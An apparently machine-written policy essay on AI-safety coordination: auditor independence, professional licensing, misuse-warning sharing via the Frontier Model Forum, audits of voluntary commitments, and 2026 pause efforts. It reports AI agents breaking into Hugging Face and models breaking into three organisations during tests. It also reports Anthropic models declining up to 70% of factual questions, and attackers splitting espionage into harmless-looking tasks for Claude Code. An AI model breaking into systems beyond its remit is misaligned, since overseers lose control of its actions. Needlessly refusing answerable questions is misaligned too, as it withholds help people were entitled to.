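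Other researchers found certified organisations that had changed little in practice. Olivier Boiral interviewed people in nine certified Canadian organisations for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) and described systems that existed largely to satisfy auditors and had little connection with daily work. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) surveyed ISO 9000-certified companies in China and found that they followed the standard more thoroughly when their customers cared about it, monitored them and were likely to punish failure.

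Who pays the auditor also matters. Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still choose and pay their own auditors. Changing that might do more for safety than adding controls to the standard.

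### Professions without a licence

A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, and practising without one is a crime. In many countries a licensed engineer must sign the plans for a bridge, so a manager cannot simply overrule her. An AI developer can release a model without such a signature. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing researchers and professionals, can expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, but the member can keep their job.

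American licensing bodies introduced an examination for software engineers in 2013. Only 81 people took it before the organisers dropped it in 2019. ACM had decided in 1999 not to support licensing, partly because it thought the field had no settled body of knowledge to examine. That objection is at least as strong for AI safety today, since specialists still disagree about which tests show that a model is safe.

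Professional bodies that don't license practitioners rely on persuasion and on the services they control. IEEE publishes standards such as IEEE 7000 (2021), which sets out steps for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. IEEE and ACM both decide what their journals and conferences will accept. Employees can also cite the two bodies' codes of ethics when they object to an order. ACM's 2018 code, for example, calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning.

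Reading a code of ethics may have little effect on its own. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical problems at work. Participants who were told to consider the ACM code when deciding what to do gave answers that did not differ detectably from the control group's.

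The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With 168 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.43 standard deviations. The stories were also hypothetical, so the study did not test whether a code helps an employee who is already worried to persuade colleagues or refuse an order. The result is still fair evidence against expecting much from publishing a code and asking developers to read it.

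IEEE is useful for international coordination mainly because its members include engineers from rival countries, but governments can interrupt their work. In May 2019, after the United States restricted trade with the Chinese company Huawei, IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. A Chinese computing society suspended some of its cooperation with IEEE in protest. IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the US Commerce Department clarified that the restrictions did not cover peer review.

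## How developers share warnings about misuse

A developer can see in its logs when someone misuses its model, but not what that person does with a competitor's model. A useful warning therefore requires action by more than one company. The first developer notices the abuse and works out how far it extends. It then decides what to disclose, since customer records are private and others could copy a method that is described in full. It passes on indicators, which are traces that other companies can search for, such as an email address, a network address or distinctive phrasing in requests. The recipients search their own systems and close any matching accounts.

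### A spying campaign in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes most of these steps in one case. Anthropic identified the attackers as a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations in several countries and broke into a handful. They told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and gave it small tasks that looked harmless in isolation.

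| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | Detected the campaign and began to investigate |
| Next ten days | Anthropic | Closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities |
| Not published | Anthropic | Notified "industry partners" |
| 13 November | Anthropic | Published its account |
| 26 November | A committee of the US House of Representatives | Asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify |
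| 17 December | Logan Graham, head of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities | Testified |

Public sources do not show whether other companies took the last step, which was to search their own systems. Anthropic did not name the partners or report whether any of them found the same group, and it acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude. The attackers relied mainly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, which left little unusual software to search for, and Anthropic's public account contains no network addresses or account details. Anthropic may have shared these privately, and if it did so in September, the eight weeks before publication did little harm. A developer it did not tell would have started looking in November.

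The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated the ten-day timeline in its letter to Anthropic, but it took the dates from Anthropic and the press, so the letter does not independently confirm them. At the committee's hearing, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025), Graham asked for "good and quick and sensitive channels" to the government and for channels between companies, Axios reported. Anthropic had by then belonged to a channel between companies for almost nine months. Graham evidently thought the existing arrangements were not enough.

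### The Frontier Model Forum

That channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and all six members are American. In March 2025 every member signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

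- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards);
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who may be behind them;
- worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or an ability to act without human control.

The agreement covers only major risks to national security and public safety. A gang that clones a daughter's voice to defraud her father would probably fall outside it, so a developer that detected the gang would have to warn its competitors some other way.

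The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and have used it to improve their safeguards. The Forum also used it to write guidance and test material for requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The Forum published no count of warnings, no response times and no example of an attack that a warning had stopped. It makes sense to keep the content of warnings secret, since anyone who reads a jailbreak can use it, but the Forum could publish members' average response time without telling attackers much.

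The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, argued before Congress in June 2026 that a channel should carry information people can act on, because important signals can get lost in a large volume of technical detail (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). This is a reason not to judge a channel by the number of warnings it carries. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law. Two senators have proposed a narrow exemption from competition law for serious AI threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

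The best-documented use of the channel concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, sometimes against the wishes of its owner. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies began using the Forum to detect unauthorized copying, mainly by Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* notes that Anthropic had identified DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as companies involved in copying.

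Meserole treats copying as a safety problem because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse the copy if its developer releases it openly. That danger is real, but each company also gains directly from helping to stop copying, which American officials estimate costs the companies billions of dollars a year in profit. A developer gains much less from a warning that protects a stranger from fraud. Cooperation against copying therefore shows that the channel works when members want to use it, but not how often they use it when the victims are other people.

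### Governments and outsiders

Many frontier developers also have voluntary channels to the US government, including to its AI testing institute. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) suggests that developers use these channels to describe a new capability or early test results before deciding what to publish. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave staff of a House committee classified briefings on their latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic was then withholding a model from general release because the model found serious security flaws so quickly.

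Such briefings help officials understand what is coming, but they do not by themselves protect a third developer, because a congressional committee cannot search that developer's logs. Officials who hear from several companies may be the only people who see a whole pattern of abuse, so protecting other developers depends heavily on whether those officials send warnings back to the industry.

Developers outside the Forum have weaker arrangements for sharing warnings. In February 2026 the Forum planned to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but it has published no results. Mistral, a French developer outside the Forum, was one of seven companies that signed a text in Paris on 9 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The signatories committed to informing others about known risks. The French presidency's announcement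 gave no timetable or penalties.

American and Chinese developers have no publicly known regular channel between them. Before talks in September 2026, American officials suggested that developers in both countries could "police themselves" and exchange information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026). The two governments then announced a dialogue and an incident channel between themselves. Analysts see the lack of private-sector involvement as one obstacle, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

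Mistrust between the companies is understandable. The same article recounts that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious copying campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. An American developer that shared its weaknesses with these companies would be helping firms that its own government accuses of theft. In a case like the 2025 spying campaign, it would also risk its indicators reaching the attackers.

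Some warnings would avoid both problems. If an American tester found that a Chinese model gave usable instructions for a biological weapon, the tester could tell the model's developer without revealing anything about American models. The developer could then fix the next version, though it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

### Developers testing each other's models

To look for weaknesses, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which avoided some errors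 but made the models less useful.

The companies were willing to publish results that embarrassed them. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. Around the same time, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. It is unclear whether the exercise made any model safer, because OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out and had its own reasons to improve on GPT-4o.

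In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic worked with their lawyers on a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for weaknesses and hidden dangers, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. Each company would have used the other's API, the interface through which programmers send requests to a model, and neither would have kept the other's data. The agreement would have covered models already on sale but not unreleased ones, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* reports.

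Accounts differ on the status of OpenAI and Anthropic's deal to stress-test each other's models, and nobody has publicly established why it failed. The Information broke the news on 21 September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reported that negotiations were still under way. A person familiar with the talks thought it was unclear whether the companies had settled the agreement before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a podcast's account that the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons".

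One of Ehsan's own explanations is that a tester learns where a rival's model fails and could use the model's answers for distillation. This seems a weak explanation for this deal, since paying customers could already send requests to the same models, the testers would have kept no data, and the companies had run similar tests the year before.

Legal liability is a more plausible obstacle. If a developer released or kept selling a model after a rival had warned it in writing, people harmed by the model could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who wants rival developers to review one another's models before release, said that the liability "would be enormous". Ehsan notes that the first company to accept outside tests creates a record that could be used against it in this way, while a company that refuses them does not. This risk makes accepting tests a costly signal. Anthropic's chief executive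 has also worried that cooperation between leading developers could break competition law.

Even a signed agreement would have done little about the year's most serious accident, in which agents using an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. The proposed terms did not cover that model.

### What published figures can show

Child-safety teams at internet companies have shared signals for longer than AI developers have, and they publish more about it. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched a programme called Lantern in November 2023. When a company catches someone abusing or grooming children, it can upload signals such as the person's username or email address, or a digital fingerprint of an image. Other companies check whether these signals match anything on their own services. They treat a match as a lead and investigate it under their own rules, because two people can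 share a username and a signal can be wrong.

During Lantern's trial, the file-storage company Mega supplied web addresses that Meta used to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. The Frontier Model Forum has not published an example like this, which names the sender, the recipient and the action taken. Lantern's participants had uploaded about 768,000 signals by the end of 2023. In 2024 they added about 296,000 and acted against more than 100,000 accounts.

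Companies may upload a backlog of signals when they join, so the smaller number in 2024 does not mean that abuse fell. It also does not follow that one signal in three led to an account's closure, because a single signal can expose several accounts and some of the closures came from earlier years' signals. Most importantly, nobody knows how many children were spared, because an offender whose account is closed may give up or quickly open another.

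Counts of AI misuse are just as ambiguous. Malpedia, a catalogue of hacking software and groups, lists one group label for Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign and 37 for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. The difference is weak evidence about misuse, because the first document describes a single case and the second covers many.

*The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008), by Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, uses a better measure, the extra time that fake bank websites stay up because companies don't share what they know. Banks hire specialist companies to remove these sites, and the companies kept their lists of sites from one another. Moore and Clayton compared the lists and showed that a site stayed up much longer when only a competitor of the company responsible for removing it knew about it. AI developers could record similar delays without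 publishing the misuse techniques.

### When abusers move elsewhere

The main objection to this effort is that abusers can go elsewhere. Open-weight models are the obvious choice because anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and remove the safeguards. Developers can't see or block these users. Most models from Chinese developers are open-weight, and Meserole cites evidence that attackers have already used DeepSeek's. Abusers could also turn to a company outside the Forum.

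Research on ordinary crime gives some reason to doubt that everyone blocked from misusing one AI model moves to another. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. They found displacement in 26% of their observations, and about as often they found that crime also fell nearby. But switching to another AI model is easier than finding another street to burgle. Websites that sell attacks to knock other sites offline are a closer comparison. After police closed 15 of these websites in December 2018, attacks fell for about ten weeks and then recovered, according to *Booting the Booters* (2019) by Ben Collier and colleagues.

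A temporary fall in misuse can still be worthwhile. Suppose a gang uses a leading model to defraud ten people a week, and the model's developer closes the gang's account. The table shows what could happen over the next ten weeks.

| What the gang does next | Victims in ten weeks |
|---|---|
| Moves to a competitor at once, because nobody has warned it | 100 |
| Needs two weeks to set up an equally good open model | 80 |
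| Needs two weeks to set up a weaker open model, then defrauds seven people a week | 56 |

The first developer closes one account in every row, so it could not see the difference in its own figures. The benefit also shrinks as open models improve. If they became as good as the leading closed models and as easy to set up, sharing warnings about accounts would do very little to stop this gang.

That point had apparently not arrived in September 2025. The spying group used an American company's closed model, where it risked detection, even though capable open models were available. It may have found Claude Code better or more convenient, and it may also have used open models. A state can afford to set up its own system, so the extra cost is probably a bigger obstacle for small-time criminals than for government hackers.

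Delay also gives defenders time. Meserole points to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which let approved security specialists use advanced models to find and fix software flaws. If they fix a flaw before attackers have a model that can find it, switching models later won't help attackers exploit it. This works less well for water companies, hospitals and local governments with outdated systems and few security staff, because they may not install a fix for months.

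## Whether companies kept the promises made at these forums

Several of the developers that exchange warnings have also promised governments to test and protect their models. Outsiders can't watch that work, so an audit of the promises relies mostly on what companies publish. The auditors break each promise into yes-or-no questions, search company documents for evidence and score each answer. Two people score the same evidence separately, because frequent disagreement suggests the promise is too vague to test.

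### The White House promises of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive audit of this kind. It covers eight promises that companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. The paper divides the promises into 30 indicators and scores each of the 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. It uses only information that the companies deliberately published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

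Two team members scored everything separately. They agreed on 75.6% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' level of agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a small gap between two companies means little.

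The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple had the lowest, 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives the average score for this promise as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, and either figure is the lowest for any promise. The two differ because of Palantir, which appears in the text among the companies with no points but has full marks in a table.

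The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, but this figure is misleading because half the companies did not make models that generate either and received full marks by default. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 83.9%, still higher than for any other promise.

Scores for the promise to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses depended heavily on the scoring rules. Companies could set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems, or include those systems in an existing bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws. Wang and colleagues treated these two options as separate indicators. Adobe had extended its existing programme to Firefly, its image generator, but had not set up a new one, so it met one of the two indicators and scored 50% for the promise.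 Salesforce claimed credit for its own bug bounty programme but scored 0 because it did not specify that the programme covered AI systems.

Adobe could reasonably object that it kept the whole promise, because the two options were alternatives. If doing either one counts as keeping the promise, eight of the 16 companies kept it in full, the other eight did not keep it at all, and the average score rises from 34% to 50%.

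A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. A company with excellent but secret protection for its model weights would score the same as one with none. Scores can also be too high, since companies earned points for self-reported practices that nobody had checked.

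Another problem is that some promises were vague. The companies committed to "protecting children", for example, without specifying how. Meta received the point for working with child-protection organisations, although the paper notes that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company received the point for reporting what its models can do, which also advertises them, but none received the point for helping citizens understand AI.

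### The Seoul promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. This promise is easier to check because it had a deadline. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later, bringing the total to 20.

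By March 2025 at least 11 companies had published a policy, including ten of the original 16, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In November 2025 eight of the 20 signatories still had no policy, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Very few of the companies that missed the deadline seem to have published a policy later.

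The published frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk, and the scores were low. The researchers acknowledge that this may be natural in a young field, but they found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

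The number of companies that kept the Seoul promise depends on what counts as keeping it. Meta and xAI appear on METR's list because they published a document. But The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, counted both among the majority of signatories that had not met every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). xAI's document was a draft, and the company did not publish a finished version until August 2025.

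Google's reporting on one model led to a more public dispute. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and people used it for about three weeks before Google published any safety information about it. Google said the March release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on an individual model and let companies withhold sensitive commercial information, which leaves unclear whether Google broke its promise.

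### The 2026 AI Safety Index

A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers conduct well beyond these promises. It grades nine developers on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The highest possible overall score is 4.3. The table adds whether each company signed at Seoul and when it first published a framework.

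| Company | Signed at Seoul | First framework | Framework grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Before the summit | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Before the summit | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Before the summit | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | After the summit | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Yes | No full framework | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No full framework | D− | 0.87 |
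| xAI | Yes | After the summit | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No full framework | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No full framework | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies also graded in the institute's previous edition, four received a lower overall grade, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a dangerous limit. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The similar Seoul promise, to hold back a model that is too risky, is probably the hardest to keep when companies are competing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

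The grades depend partly on the Future of Life Institute's own views. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, whose models anyone can download and modify, objected that the index does not suit its approach to developing them. The objection is fair for some tests of safeguards, but an open model can still be dangerous, and Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework.

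### Whether the promises changed anything

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit and that the summit's commitments drew on them, so the summit cannot have caused those frameworks. It is more likely to have caused the later ones. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published policies in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the summit's deadline, which would be very unlikely if each had followed its own timetable. The deadline probably determined when these documents appeared, and perhaps whether some of them appeared at all. It is less clear that the companies tested or released models differently as a result. In the index, the three companies that had frameworks before the summit also have higher framework grades than Meta and xAI, which published theirs afterward.

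Comparing signatories with other companies is difficult because the index covers only two non-signatories, both Chinese. Z.ai signed and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet they have the same framework grade and almost the same overall score. The Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Signing seems to have made little visible difference to Z.ai, though this is only one pair of companies.

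All 16 companies in the audit of the White House promises had signed them, so the audit cannot compare signers with non-signers. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better, which would be selection bias.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74.4% on average, and the other companies scored 40.7%. About five of the 34 points between the groups come from two indicators that companies met mostly by being members, because the Forum shares information between companies. Most of the remaining gap could reflect the members' size, safety staff and earlier habits as easily as anything they learned from one another.

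### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of control, and the table shows what an outside audit of each would need.

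| What the companies agreed to | Evidence an audit would need |
|---|---|
| Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent unintended hacking | A dated list of controls and a public record of incidents |
| Give an internal team the power to check the controls and ensure that problems are fixed | Whether the team can stop a release, and how many problems it found and fixed |
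| Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | The auditor's name, who pays it, what it could examine and what it concluded |
| Give an independent committee of the board oversight of all this | Members' ties to the company, and what they did with the reports they received |

The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and is not a law. A company that lied to its customers about keeping the promise might still break the law against deceptive business claims, but one that quietly did less than it promised would be much harder to catch.

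The promise to prevent unintended hacking may be the easiest to test, because a business can report a break-in by another company's AI agents even if the developer says nothing. The other three layers take place inside the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass very different audits.

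The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This is the part of the accord closest to continuous coordination. It could solve the problem of incompatible audits if the meetings produced common tests and the companies published their results. Companies writing their own test would have a reason to make it easy, so outsiders would need to see the pass mark as well as the results.

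Auditors would also need to know what each company was doing before it signed. The 2026 index offers a partial baseline for every signatory except Nvidia. In June 2026, for example, the reviewers found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' approval, and they wanted OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to override its safety advisers. If those arrangements changed within a year, the accord would be one possible cause, but it would have achieved very little if the companies only gave their existing teams new titles.

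### From promises to law

Some of the earlier voluntary promises have become law. California's SB 53 makes safety frameworks compulsory and requires the largest developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they deploy it. The reporting rule should make disputes like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro less common. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties cover much of what companies promised the White House in 2023, including protecting model weights, the promise on which they scored worst. The Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated images and sound.

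The promise to hold back a dangerous model has had less success. SB 53 omits it. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a version in which signatories go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, but each signatory decides what counts as acceptable.

This record somewhat supports starting with voluntary commitments. Legislators could copy a practice that several companies had already tried, and those companies had less reason to fight a law that required what they already did. Voluntary commitments can also outlast binding rules, as the White House commitments did when the government rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

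Promises may also replace law. The companies meant the 2023 commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, but nothing guaranteed that it would. The 2026 accord also leaves open whether regulation will follow. It includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), while Trump described the arrangement as self-policing.

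A promise can remain vague when it becomes law. A regulator can penalise a company for breaking its own framework only if the framework is precise enough for the regulator to identify a breach. A company that has promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards" can comply by holding one meeting and changing nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Negotiators could do this while a promise is still voluntary, so that a later law could adopt wording that people had already tested.

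## Attempts by developers to slow down together

Companies have found it hardest to keep their promise to hold back a dangerous model, because a company that keeps it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. During 2026, the leading American developers discussed this problem in public, asked governments for help and stopped parts of their work several times. If communication can ease a race between developers, there should be some sign of it in that year's record.

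### From a conditional pledge to a joint request

Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, included a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model similarly takes only as much care as its lead allows. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, so a pledge with this condition might seldom apply.

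OpenAI's charter has roughly the opposite condition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the company's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. The two pledges could in principle work together, since Anthropic would have the lead it needs to pause if OpenAI fell behind and stopped. But each company decides for itself whether its condition holds, and there is no public record of OpenAI deciding that a rival qualified.

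On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

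That is a sensible condition for a player in a stag hunt, but it doesn't settle who stops first. If three developers each promise to stop only once the other two have stopped, all three can keep their promises without ever stopping. *What happens when AI no longer needs us to improve* (Babu, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged developers would need rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who oversees it. OpenAI proposed a possible overseer the following week. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that it wanted an international organisation able to slow frontier development when necessary.

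Employees of the rival companies then published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A launch-day copy of the signatures (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) lists 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, and the total later passed 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), puts the early signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

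The modest request probably explains much of this support. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause, only the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A company gives up nothing by endorsing such a letter, so the endorsements are cheap talk. Cheap talk could still help in a stag hunt, where each company would cooperate if it expected the others to.

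Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. AI had begun to speed up its own development since about that summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

- every frontier developer gives independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's;
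- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The briefing put their concerns before both the American and Chinese governments.

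### Evaluators inside the companies

The promises about embedded evaluators are the clearest case in 2026 of one developer responding to another's commitment with its own. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei names METR as a possible evaluator and compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

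On-site evaluators could detect a breach sooner, since they might notice a skipped test within days. But this helps rival companies only if they hear about the breach, and an evaluator who reports only to the host company leaves them as uncertain as before.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. This is one commentator's judgment rather than the finding of an audit. The companies also have a good reason to keep some information secret, because news of what a model can do can make a close race more dangerous. An evaluator could avoid this danger by telling rivals only whether a company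 followed its procedure. The reliability of the evaluations will also depend heavily on who chooses and pays the evaluators, as it did with pollution audits in Gujarat.

### What the developers stopped, and why

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped several pieces of work between July and September. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (both 2026), and on reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

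| Developer and time | What it stopped | What had gone wrong | What rivals released around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | A research model; some reinforcement learning, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Meta's Muse Glimmer; xAI's Grok 4.6 |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External cyber evaluations; riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Its models broke into three organisations during faulty tests | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
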